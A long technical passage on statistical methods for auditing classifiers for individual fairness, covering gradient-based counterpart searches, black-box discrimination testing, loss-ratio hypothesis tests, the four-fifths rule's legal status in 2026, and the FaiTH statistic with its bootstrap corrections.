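In the ordinary gradient flow, how far an input travels in a given time depends on the size of its gradient. The signed flow moves each feature by at most the flow time, however large the gradient, so running it until $T = r$ keeps every feature within $r$ of its starting value without clipping. For the applicant at 0.73 in the previous section, a flow time of 1 moves the free feature by exactly one standard deviation under either model. The loss ratio is 4.2 for a feature weight of 2 and 1.18 for a weight of 0.2.

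The drawback is that the path may not be unique. Suppose the loss depends only on the first feature. That feature has to move at full speed, but the second can move in any way within the speed limit without affecting the loss, so many paths satisfy the condition. For this reason, Weigand and colleagues prove convergence only along some sequence of shrinking step sizes, and different sequences could lead to different curves. Most software doesn't move a feature whose derivative is exactly zero, but it moves a feature with a derivative of $10^{-9}$ as far as the most influential one. An auditor therefore can't infer which features matter from which ones moved.

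Clipping also suits only limits that apply to each feature separately. If the step is limited in the same way, stepping and then clipping gives the best point, to first order, that respects both limits. With a Euclidean limit it generally doesn't, even if the steps are Euclidean too, so for other norms the convergence proof covers only the part of the path before it reaches the limit.

### Signed steps under a fair metric

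A fairness audit needs further changes because signed steps treat all features alike. In the example with hours and education, a model that scores people on hours alone has a gradient only in hours. A signed step would change only hours, adding a fair distance of 0.6 per unit, although moving both features along the free direction would add none.

Doherty and colleagues adapt the two methods as Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD. For a weighted norm, they move feature $i$ by $r/\sqrt{\theta_i}$, so a feature with a weight of 0.01 moves ten times as far as one with a weight of 1. For a Mahalanobis distance, the points within the limit form an ellipsoid around the original, and they scale each feature's step to the ellipsoid's extent along that feature's axis. The resulting point can lie outside the ellipsoid, so they use a line search to bring it back inside.

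Their claim that the weighted version needs no such check holds if the limit applies to each feature separately, but not for their formula with $p = 2$. Each feature that moves then adds $r^2$ to the squared distance, so if 12 features move, the counterpart ends up about 3.5 times as far away as the limit allows. An auditor should pull the counterpart back in both versions. With the sensitive-subspace metric, the ellipsoid is unbounded along the free directions, so the auditor has to cap movement there separately.

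Both methods return the largest change in the model's output within the limit, and Doherty and colleagues run them on a random sample of inputs. They report the smallest $\delta$ that no sampled change exceeds. By their formula, a sample of

$$n > \frac{1}{2a^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

estimates the share of inputs that pass to within $a$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$. With both set to 0.05, that means 738 inputs. Far fewer are enough to bound the share that exceed $\delta$. If $\delta$ is the largest change among 59 sampled inputs, the chance that more than 5% of the population exceeds it is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. Either statement covers only the changes that the search can find.

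Doherty and colleagues used the methods to compare ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, which average their predictions over many random draws of the weights. On Adult and Folktables, another fairness benchmark, Bayesian networks fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, had a smaller $\delta$ for nearly every architecture. $\delta$ halved when they averaged 50 draws instead of using one. They suggest that averaging makes the gradients smaller. Smaller gradients could also make a gradient search less effective, so part of the difference may come from the search.

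### Adding noise to the flow

Xu and Zhu add a random push to each step of the penalised search. With $J$ for the penalised loss, as before, and $\sigma$ for the noise level, the step is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla J(x_k) + \sqrt{2\lambda\sigma\eta}\;\xi_k,$$

where each entry of $\xi_k$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0$, this is Sinha and colleagues' step again. With noise, copies of the same record end up in different places. After a long run, a copy is at $x$ with probability density proportional to

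$$e^{J(x)/(\lambda\sigma)},$$

so most copies gather near high peaks of $J$, but not all at the same point. If the loss is close to a straight line and the penalty is plain squared distance, the copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the small-change solution, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma/2}$ in each feature. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the value Xu and Zhu used in training image classifiers, that is about 0.16. The same cloud could come from a flow without noise that pushes copies away from crowded regions, an equivalence that Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, derive for flows of this general type.

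Noise can help the search for the applicant at 0.95, which at a penalty weight of 1 stopped at a minor peak and missed a higher one farther away. The values of $J$ are 0.07 at the near peak, 0.04 in the dip beyond it and 0.57 at the far peak. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the long-run density at the far peak is more than 20,000 times the density at the near one, and the dip is shallow enough for copies to cross easily, given enough time. At $T = 5$, though, many copies would still be on the near side, because the lowest point of the dip is about one unit from the near peak in the first feature, and noise alone moves a feature by only about 0.7 in that time.

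A variant with births and deaths speeds this up. Each copy carries a weight $w$, which the program updates after every step and then rescales so that the weights add up to 1:

$$w \leftarrow w^{\,1-\lambda\sigma\eta_w}\, e^{\eta_w J(x)}.$$

The constant $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weights change. When a copy's weight falls below a threshold, the program moves it to the location of another copy chosen at random and splits their combined weight equally between them. If one copy of the applicant's record sits at each peak and $\eta_w = 1$, the copy at the far peak has about ten times the other's weight after five steps. The variant can't discover a peak, so one copy has to reach it before the rest can follow. Xu and Zhu add that the theory behind the faster convergence requires a good starting distribution, which nobody can verify in these problems, though they observed the speed-up in practice.

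They built the sampler for robust training, not auditing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they trained a network on the noisy counterparts and then attacked it with PGD at a Euclidean limit of 0.01. The network misclassified 22% of the attacked test images, or 21% when trained with the birth–death variant, compared with 48% when trained with the noiseless method. It did worse on unaltered images, misclassifying 12% against the noiseless method's 6%. These figures measure how useful the counterparts are for training, which is not quite the same as how well they expose an existing model's faults. In a separate experiment with a face gender classifier, the sampler turned three copies of the same photograph into visibly different faces, whereas a deterministic search returns only one.

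An auditor can use the sampler by holding the model fixed. But noise can lower the loss, so a ratio below 1 no longer indicates a numerical error. The auditor must also decide whether to average over the copies or take the worst one, which gets worse as the number of copies grows. The biggest difficulty is that no penalty limits the noise in free directions. With the Adult study's settings of $\lambda = 50$ and $T = 5$, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ would by itself move a free feature by about five standard deviations. A fairness audit would need much less noise in those directions.

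Xu and Zhu also suggest taking earlier samples from the same run when the final ones look unrealistic. This is reasonable in training, but an auditor who chooses the stopping point after seeing the losses can make the result look better or worse.

### Learning one map for all inputs

All these searches start again for every new person. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead train a neural network $T$ that takes an input and returns its counterpart directly. In the notation used here, the target is

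$$\max_T\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(T(x)),y)-\lambda\|T(x)-x\|^2\big].$$

The best map would send each input to the point that maximises that input's penalised loss, so the problem is the same as before, but the network can generalise to inputs it wasn't trained on.

Training repeatedly moves each training point a step uphill on the penalised loss, adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss at the moved points, and adjusts the map so that its outputs match the moved points. For images, Cheng and colleagues worked in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers and back. They used 1,000 MNIST digits, each compressed to 32 numbers, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, each compressed to 256. When they applied the trained map to test digits, the changes looked similar to those for the nearest training digits.

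Some test digits changed towards a different class. This is useful for generating difficult examples, but if a 3 has really become an 8, the model should classify it as an 8, and the auditor can't keep the old label. The penalty in the MNIST run was weak, with $\lambda$ about 0.06.

Cheng and colleagues propose the method for generating worst-case samples, including for stress testing, but their experiments train the classifier together with the map and do not audit a finished model. An auditor could freeze the classifier, train the map on separate records and then produce each new counterpart with one pass through the network. This would save effort when the auditor checks the same model on new applicants every month. But because the map is an approximation, it can miss harmful changes that a direct search would find, and it can also lower the loss for some people.

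### Estimating gradients from outputs

An auditor with only black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. If the model returns probabilities, the auditor can compute the loss from them and use

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x+he_i)-\ell(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only feature $i$ and $h$ is a small number. With $n$ features, this takes $n+1$ queries per gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, send the altered records to the model in one batch, which saves a great deal of time on wide datasets. It doesn't reduce the number of records, so a provider that charges per record would charge the same.

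With 12 features, repeating the Adult study's 500-step flow for about 9,000 people would take 58.5 million queries. Under a sensitive-subspace metric with two free directions and a large penalty elsewhere, the auditor could estimate the slope along those two directions alone. That would take three queries per step, or 13.5 million in total.

The step $h$ can be too large or too small. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $h$. For example, the slope of $x^2$ at $x = 2$ is 4, and a step of 0.001 gives an estimate of 4.001. But if a service rounds its probabilities to three decimal places and the true slope is 0.16, a step of 0.001 changes the probability by only 0.00016, which the rounding usually hides.

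### Searching for people instead of changes

Wang and colleagues use these estimates in their program, MAFT. Like ADF and EIDIG, it fixes a change in advance and searches for people it affects, whereas the gradient flow starts from a real person and searches for the most harmful change. In all three programs, a record is discriminatory if altering only protected attributes, such as sex or age, changes the decision. They don't need a full fair metric, because each pair differs only in those attributes. However, the attributes must be among the model's inputs, which rules out classifiers like the one Maity and colleagues audited.

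EIDIG and MAFT search as follows:

1. Sort the training records into clusters and draw starting records from each cluster in turn.
2. List every copy of a record that differs only in protected attributes. If any copy gets a different decision, save the record.
3. Otherwise, pick the copy whose output differs most from the record's and compute the gradient at both. Where the two gradients have the same sign, change that feature in both records so that the model becomes less confident, in the hope that one of them crosses the cutoff before the other. Go back to step 2, up to ten times.
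4. Around each saved record, make further small changes, mostly to features with little influence on the output, and save any new cases.

ADF, the oldest of the three, uses the gradient of the loss. EIDIG uses the gradient of the output, which is quicker to compute. It also carries over half of the previous gradient at each step to help the search escape local optima. ADF and EIDIG both need white-box access. MAFT follows EIDIG but estimates the gradients from the model's outputs.

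Wang and colleagues compared the programs on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using six-layer networks. The table compares MAFT with ADF, EIDIG and AEQUITAS, an earlier black-box program.

| MAFT compared with | Cases found | Cases per second |
|---|---|---|
| ADF (white-box) | 7.9% more | 71% more |
| EIDIG (white-box) | 5.6% more | 16% fewer |
| AEQUITAS (black-box) | 14.7 times as many | 28% fewer |

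ADF, EIDIG and MAFT did not differ significantly in the number of cases they found, and EIDIG and MAFT did not differ significantly in speed. So estimated gradients worked about as well as real ones in this setting. One likely reason is that the search doesn't need much precision, since step 3 uses only the signs of the gradients and step 4 uses only their relative sizes. The estimates were also fairly accurate, with an average cosine similarity to the real gradients above 0.8 on most of the 14 combinations.

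These counts are useful for comparing search programs but not models, because a longer search finds more cases. The search only requires each feature to stay within its allowed range, so a saved record may be unlike any real person. An auditor would use such a program to collect examples for investigation or retraining, and another method to estimate how common the problem is.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustFair*, also object that these searches ignore accuracy. A model passes if it makes the same mistake about a person and every copy. Their program uses loss gradients at the original record and its copy to look for wrong predictions, unequal predictions, or both. It found 2.2 to 7.8 times as many unequal predictions as the white-box programs they compared it with. But each new record needs a label, which they infer from a first-order estimate of the model's loss. If the model is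 wrong in that region, the inferred label may be wrong too.

### Categories and text

A flow moves a feature through intermediate values, which categories don't have. Datasets often store a category such as family relationship as a set of columns, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A flow that starts from a husband's record could end with 0.4 in the husband column and 0.7 in the wife column, which isn't a valid record. Rounding makes it valid, but the auditor then has to recompute the loss, which may be lower than at the end of the flow or even lower than the original loss.

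Wang and colleagues avoid fractions by sorting continuous features into categories too. They recommend moving one category at a time ($h = 1$), the smallest change possible in such data. The resulting estimate approximates a slope poorly, but it measures exactly what one real change does to the output. A step of one makes sense for age bands. For occupations, the order of the codes is arbitrary, so the same step could change "clerk" to "farmer". Trying every category is safer when there are few of them.

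If the model returns only a decision, Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as a probability of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. They call this coarse. As with the 0-1 loss, the estimate is zero unless the step crosses the cutoff.

The problem is worse for text. A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so an auditor with access to the model's internals can run a flow on them, and Doherty and colleagues note that their attacks extend to metrics on embeddings. But the flow usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. The result measures how sensitive the rest of the model is to changes in the embeddings, and no user could type the input that produced it. Replacing each moved embedding with the nearest real token gives text again, but may undo the change or alter the meaning. The image experiments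 avoided part of this problem because their autoencoders could turn any point back into a picture that a person could inspect.

### Score-only audits of language models

Commercial language models often accept only text and return only text or scores. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) audits such models without constructing counterparts. Its method, BAFA, estimates a gap between two groups on real, labelled texts. For a model that scores comments for toxicity, the gap is the AUC for comments about one group minus the AUC for comments about the other. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

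BAFA is designed to estimate this gap with few paid queries. It first uses the audited model to score a small, balanced sample. Then it trains two smaller language models to reproduce those scores within a tolerance, one making the gap over the whole collection as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two values. BAFA next queries the audited model on the texts where the two smaller models' scores differ most, and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough.

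Hartmann and colleagues compared it with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within each group and label. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a threshold.

| Audited model | Error threshold | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
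| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, comes from a favourable case. Hartmann and colleagues built the toxicity classifier themselves and flipped training labels to create a gap of about 0.14. The classifier is also a variant of BERT, the kind of network BAFA trains as its small models. On the commercial model, the saving at the same threshold was a factor of five. The looser threshold of 0.05 is not a useful test there, because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor who always answered zero would have met it.

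The result also describes groups, so the model could treat individuals unequally even if the gap is near zero. An auditor who wants pairs can edit real texts, for example by swapping the name in a biography, and compare the two scores. This method resembles the résumé study by Bertrand and Mullainathan. It takes two queries per text and no gradients, but it tests only the edits the auditor thought of beforehand.

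## Turning pairs of losses into a test

When the search ends, the auditor has two losses for each person in the audit data, one at the original record and one at the counterpart. Maity and colleagues divide the second by the first. If $x_i'$ is the counterpart of $x_i$, the loss ratio for example $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\ell(f(x_i'),\,y_i)}{\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)}.$$

The loan applicant whose loss went from 0.22 to 0.92 has a ratio of about 4.1. The auditor wants to know the average ratio over everyone the model might score, but has data on only a sample of them. This population average is the audit value, $\mu = \mathbb{E}_P[r]$. The null hypothesis is that $\mu$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\delta > 1$, and the alternative is that $\mu$ is larger than $\delta$. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis only on strong evidence.

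### From a sample average to a verdict

The auditor computes the average ratio in the sample and its standard deviation:

$$S_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i, \qquad V_n^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (r_i - S_n)^2.$$

Suppose the auditor settled on the model and on the rule for finding counterparts before looking at the data, and that the data are a random sample. The ratios are then independent draws from one distribution, and the central limit theorem applies to their average. In large samples the error in $S_n$ is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to that of a single ratio divided by $\sqrt n$. Nobody knows the standard deviation of a single ratio, but $V_n$ converges to it, and Slutsky's theorem allows the substitution:

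$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(S_n-\mu)}{V_n} \;\to\; \mathcal N(0,1).$$

This gives a two-sided 95% interval for the audit value and a one-sided lower bound:

$$S_n \pm 1.96\,\frac{V_n}{\sqrt n}, \qquad T_n = S_n - 1.645\,\frac{V_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if $T_n > \delta$. ($T_n$ is unrelated to the flow time $T$.) As the sample grows, the chance of rejection tends to 0% if the audit value is below the tolerance, 5% if it equals the tolerance, and 100% if it is above. For a different false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the auditor replaces 1.645 with the normal quantile $z_{1-\alpha}$.

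Maity and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The gradient of the penalised loss is Lipschitz, so each example has exactly one counterpart.
- The loss ratio has a finite mean and variance.
- The model is independent of the audit data. Models usually fit their training examples too well, which makes the starting losses there unusually small and would tend to inflate the ratios.

Here are two audits with the same average and spread but different sample sizes.

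| | 1,000 people | 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| $S_n$ | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| $V_n$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $V_n/\sqrt n$ | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 95% interval | 1.28 to 1.52 | 1.20 to 1.60 |
| $T_n$ | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Verdict at $\delta = 1.25$ | reject | do not reject |

With these figures, 482 people is the smallest sample that leads to rejection.

A standard deviation of 2.0 around an average of 1.40 should prompt the auditor to look closer. An exact flow can't produce a ratio below 1, so the ratios must be badly skewed. One population that fits has 99% of people at a ratio of 1.2 and 1% at 21.2. For that population, an audit of 400 people rejects at 1.25 only about 37% of the time, because it often draws too few of the 1% with the high ratio. An audit of 1,000 people rejects about 87% of the time.

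Skew also makes the normal approximation's error rate too low on one side and too high on the other. If the tolerance were 1.40, exactly this population's audit value, the test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but with 400 people it does so about 2% of the time. A sample with many extreme ratios has a high average but also a high $V_n$, which brings the lower bound back down. The upper end of the two-sided interval should fall below the true value 2.5% of the time but does so about 9% of the time. So when ratios are skewed, a rejection is somewhat more reliable than the nominal error rate suggests, and a reassuringly low upper limit is less reliable.

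### Where the 1.25 comes from

The auditor has to choose the tolerance $\delta$. Maity and colleagues base theirs on the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which compares selection rates, such as the share of applicants an employer hires from each group. If the group with the highest rate has a rate of 60%, every other group should have a rate of at least 48%. Maity and colleagues invert the fraction and apply it to losses, so an individual's loss may rise to at most five-fourths of its original value, which gives $\delta = 1.25$.

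A conventional number is useful, and they present it as a general choice that an auditor may change. But their derivation of it is weak in several places.

The test limits the average ratio, not any individual's loss. In the skewed population above, it therefore tends to reject a model whose ratio stays within 1.25 for 99% of people. It would also pass a model that multiplies the losses of a small enough group by 20 and leaves most people's losses unchanged.

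The four-fifths rule compares the hiring rates of real groups, whereas the loss ratio compares the model's loss on a real person with its loss on a constructed one, chosen by the auditor because the model does badly on it. An employer could comfortably satisfy the rule and still have an audit value of 5, or fail the rule and have a low audit value.

Inverting the four-fifths standard to apply it to losses also changes what it measures, from good outcomes to bad ones, so a five-fourths limit on losses is not equivalent to a four-fifths limit on selection rates. If a model is right about 90% of one group and 72% of another, its accuracy just meets a four-fifths standard, but its error rates are 10% and 28%, a ratio of 2.8. A higher loss also doesn't always mean worse treatment. If the model rates a low earner's counterpart as a high earner, the loss goes up, but a lender would treat the counterpart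 better.

Cutting the probability of the true label to four-fifths of its value changes the cross-entropy loss from $-\ln p$ to $-\ln(0.8p)$, an increase of about 0.22 regardless of $p$. A four-fifths rule for probabilities would therefore be a limit on the difference between the two losses. The table shows how much this differs from a limit on their ratio.

| Original probability | Lowest allowed by a loss ratio of 1.25 | Four-fifths of the original | Loss ratio at four-fifths |
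|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.134 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.757 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9875 | 0.792 | 23 |

The loss ratio is far stricter than the rule it is based on when predictions are confident, and more lenient for people the model already gets badly wrong.

### The rule's legal standing in late 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines cover employment, not lending. Under them, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure. An employer that fails the four-fifths comparison can still defend its hiring procedure. The loss-ratio test has no later step for such a defense, so any justification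 for treating two people differently has to be built into the metric.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which describes the guidelines as still in effect but unconstitutional. It argues that they impose liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders dispute this, objecting that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has long treated the two halves of the statute as compatible.

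The federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The EEOC's published agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though the EEOC said this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

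Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so it would remain law even if the guidelines were withdrawn. Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* warns employers that it remains a viable theory even if federal agencies stop pursuing it. Many states have been adding it to their own statutes, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. An auditor can keep using 1.25 but should call it a convention, because it never had legal force for model losses and the rule that inspired it may soon lose its main federal support.

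### Counting errors instead of losses

The loss ratio doesn't work with the 0-1 loss, which an auditor might use to count wrong decisions. If the model classifies someone correctly, the original loss is 0, so the ratio is 0/0 if the counterpart is also classified correctly and 1/0 if it isn't. The ratio is defined only for people the model already gets wrong, which leaves out everyone the audit is meant to find.

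Maity and colleagues therefore average first and divide afterwards. Let $B_n$ be the error rate on the original records and $A_n$ the error rate on their counterparts. The statistic is the ratio of means $\tilde S_n = A_n/B_n$, and its lower bound is

$$\tilde T_n = \tilde S_n - \frac{1.645}{B_n^2}\sqrt{\frac{A_n^2 v_{22} + B_n^2 v_{11} - 2A_nB_n v_{12}}{n}}.$$

Here $v_{11}$ and $v_{22}$ are the average squared losses at the counterparts and the originals, and $v_{12}$ is the average product of the two losses. With 0-1 losses, these equal $A_n$, $B_n$ and the share of people the model misclassifies at both points. The formula comes from the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a linear function near its true value and applies the central limit theorem to that function.

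For a model with two classes and a cutoff of 0.5, the formula gets simpler. The cross-entropy at the end of an exact flow is never lower than at the start, so a wrong prediction never becomes right, and the share wrong at both points equals $B_n$. The lower bound reduces to

$$\tilde T_n = \frac{A_n}{B_n} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{A_n(A_n-B_n)}{n\,B_n^3}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 people wrong, and 280 of their counterparts. The ratio of the error rates is 1.40 and its lower bound is 1.31, so the auditor rejects at a threshold of 1.25. If the auditor mistakenly treated the two error rates as coming from separate samples instead of the same people, the lower bound would be 1.21 and the model would pass.

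The error-rate version ignores any change that doesn't flip a decision, and its tolerance depends heavily on the model's original error rate. With a threshold of 1.25, the error rate may rise by five percentage points on counterparts if it starts at about 20%, but by only one point if it starts at about 4%. It is hard to see why the more accurate model should have to meet the tighter limit.

### Ratio or difference

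The same complaint applies to the loss ratio, and the main alternative is to subtract the losses. Maity and colleagues prefer the ratio because, unlike a difference, it has no units. For the same counterparts, an auditor who computes cross-entropy in base 2 gets differences 1.44 times as large as one who uses natural logarithms, so a tolerance for the difference is meaningful only for a particular loss.

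However, a ratio also depends on the loss function. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the gradient, so the search finds the same counterparts and the differences stay the same. But adding 0.1 to both of the loan applicant's losses reduces her ratio from 4.1 to 3.1.

The more serious drawback is that a small increase in loss can produce a large ratio when the original loss is close to zero. Consider one person whose loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and another whose loss rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The differences are almost the same, 0.09 and 0.10, but the ratios are 10 and 1.1. Their average, 5.55, comes almost entirely from the first person, whom the model still classifies correctly with a probability of about 0.90. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that small original losses inflate the variance and reduce the test's power. They add that the false-alarm rate remains under control. This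 is true in the limit and, judging by the skewed population above, the test tends to err on the cautious side in smaller samples.

For smooth losses, an auditor could also divide the average loss at the counterparts by the average loss at the originals, as in the error-rate version. For these two people that gives $1.20/1.01 \approx 1.19$. This is the same as averaging the individual ratios with weights proportional to the original losses, so it has no units either, and a tiny original loss can't dominate it. But it gives most weight to people for whom the model already performs poorly, so it could fail to reveal that a model is accurate about people in one group only when their records look typical of that group. None of the three summaries is right for every purpose, but an auditor can calculate and report all three from the same pairs of losses.

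### What the error guarantee covers

If the null hypothesis is true, the auditor will reject it at most about 5% of the time in large samples. The value of this guarantee depends on the null hypothesis, which is a weaker claim than "this model is fair".

The audit value depends on the counterparts, which depend on the metric, the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the flow time $T$, so changing any of these changes the null hypothesis. The guarantee holds at any flow time only because each flow time has its own null hypothesis. The test can therefore be correct both when it passes a model at a short $T$ and when it rejects the same model at a long one. If the metric treats a legitimate qualification as irrelevant, the test may reliably reject a model for using that qualification, and this would not be a false alarm in the statistical sense.

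The auditor also has to fix the settings before seeing the ratios. An auditor who tries six flow times and reports whichever one leads to rejection has a false-alarm rate above 5%, though it's hard to say how far above because the six results are correlated.

The theorem also treats the metric as fixed. When Maity and colleagues discuss learned metrics in an appendix, they assume that the auditor learns the metric from a separate dataset. Their Adult study instead learned it from the audited records, which they defend by saying that the classifiers had seen only the training data. That makes the classifiers independent of the audited records, but the metric still depends on them. Each loss ratio therefore depends slightly on everyone else's record, and the argument from independent draws no longer holds as stated.

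How much this matters depends on the question. If the auditor only wants to know whether the model passes under this particular learned metric, the harm is probably small, since two logistic regressions fitted to about 9,000 records can't adapt much to any one of them. If the question is about the metric those regressions would produce with unlimited data, the problem is bigger, because the error in the learned metric typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the sampling error in $S_n$, and $V_n$ leaves it out. To answer the first question properly, the auditor could learn the metric on half the records and test on the other half, which makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide. For the second, the auditor could resample the records many times and refit the metric each time.

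Passing the test doesn't show that a model is fair. Maity and colleagues write that controlling false alarms "allows us to certify whether an ML model will behave fairly at test time", but certification requires guarding against the opposite mistake, passing an unfair model. In the skewed population, whose audit value is 1.40, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of the 1% with extreme ratios. Every ratio in the sample is then 1.2, $V_n$ is zero, and the audit appears to have established an acceptable value with perfect precision.

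To support a claim of fairness, the auditor has to reverse the test. The null hypothesis becomes that the audit value is at least $\delta$, and the auditor rejects it only if the upper bound, $S_n + 1.645\,V_n/\sqrt n$, is below $\delta$. In the example with 400 people, the upper bound is 1.56, well above 1.25, so the audit can't show that the value is below 1.25, and it can't show that the value exceeds 1.25 either. The reversed test can still fail when ratios are skewed, as the sample of 100 shows, and it doesn't cover counterparts that the flow didn't reach.

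### FaiTH, the earlier test

The FaiTH statistic of Xue and colleagues is the largest rise in average loss within a budget $\varepsilon$, measured as a difference in losses rather than a ratio. Because the test assumes a finite set of possible records, the auditor can compute the maximum exactly.

Number the possible labelled records from 1 to $K$. Let $f_i$ be the share of the audit data with record $i$, $l_i$ the model's loss on it, and $C_{ij}$ the squared fair distance between records $i$ and $j$. The auditor chooses $\Pi_{ij}$, the share of people to move from $i$ to $j$:

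$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(l_j-l_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=f_i \;\text{ for all } i,\qquad \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\Pi_{ij}\le\varepsilon.$$

The first constraint accounts for everyone in the data, and the second keeps the average cost within the budget. A further rule sets $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero for forbidden moves, such as a change of label. The objective and constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so standard software finds the exact optimum. The problem depends on the model only through the losses $l_i$, which the auditor gets from the model's output on each possible record.

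FaiTH requires a finite list of possible records, which is a severe restriction. Twelve features with five values each allow 244 million records, and the linear program has a variable for every pair of records. FaiTH therefore suits data with a few coarse categories.

### Why FaiTH needs a different bootstrap

$S_n$ is an average, so the central limit theorem applies directly. FaiTH is the solution of an optimisation problem, and its value can have a kink where the best plan changes. Xue and colleagues prove that the error in the statistic, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to the smallest of a family of normal variables, one for each solution of the dual problem. The limit is therefore normal if the dual has one solution, but generally not if it has several.

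For a small example, suppose that the model is right about a share $f$ of people but would misclassify them after a move that costs 0.1, and that no move raises the loss for anyone else. With a budget of 0.02, the auditor can move at most 20% of people, so under 0-1 loss the statistic is

$$\psi(f)=\min(f,\;0.2).$$

If the true share is 0.1, the statistic is the share in the sample, and its error is close to normal. If the true share is 0.3, the budget runs out first and the statistic is always 0.2. If the true share is exactly 0.2, the statistic is 0.2 in about half of all samples and lower in the rest, so its error is never positive and its distribution is far from normal.

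Xue and colleagues describe the limit as generally non-Gaussian, but they also say that a single dual solution is the generic case. The example suggests why there is some truth in both descriptions. The kink matters in the limit only if the budget exactly matches a batch of moves, which would be a coincidence. In a sample of 400, however, the share typically varies by about 0.02 in either direction, so a true share of 0.21 is close enough to spoil the normal approximation.

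The ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by drawing many new samples of size $n$ from the data, with replacement, and recomputing the statistic each time. It fails at such a kink because the resamples stay too close to the original sample to reveal it. If the true share is 0.2 and a sample of 1,600 people gives 0.22, nearly every resample has a share above 0.2 and gives a statistic of exactly 0.2, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the statistic hardly varies. If the sample gives 0.18, the resamples scatter evenly on both sides of 0.18, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the statistic follows a normal curve.

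Xue and colleagues use two alternatives:

- The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws much smaller resamples. Their rule of thumb is $m = 2\sqrt n$, or 80 people out of 1,600. The share in a resample of 80 varies by about 0.045, several times the typical error of 0.01 in the original sample, so the resamples fall on both sides of the kink in roughly the right proportions.
- The numerical bootstrap adds random normal disturbances to the observed shares, scaled by about $n^{-1/4}$. It discards any draw that makes a share negative, recomputes the statistic, and divides the change by the scale.

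Let $c^*_q$ be the value that a fraction $q$ of the rescaled bootstrap errors don't exceed. The auditor rejects if

$$\psi(f_n)-\frac{c^*_{0.95}}{\sqrt n} > \delta,$$

which is the same rule as $T_n > \delta$, with a bootstrap quantile in place of $1.645\,V_n$. As a quick check for trouble, Xue and colleagues suggest looking at the ordinary bootstrap distribution. If it isn't bell-shaped, the ordinary method has probably failed.

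### FaiTH on the COMPAS data

Xue and colleagues audited classifiers that they had trained on the COMPAS data, although they say in their abstract that they reveal biases in the COMPAS tool itself. They trained each classifier on 70% of the records, audited it on the other 30%, and repeated this 50 times with 0-1 loss. Under their metric, two people who differ only in race or sex are at distance zero and all other pairs are infinitely far apart.

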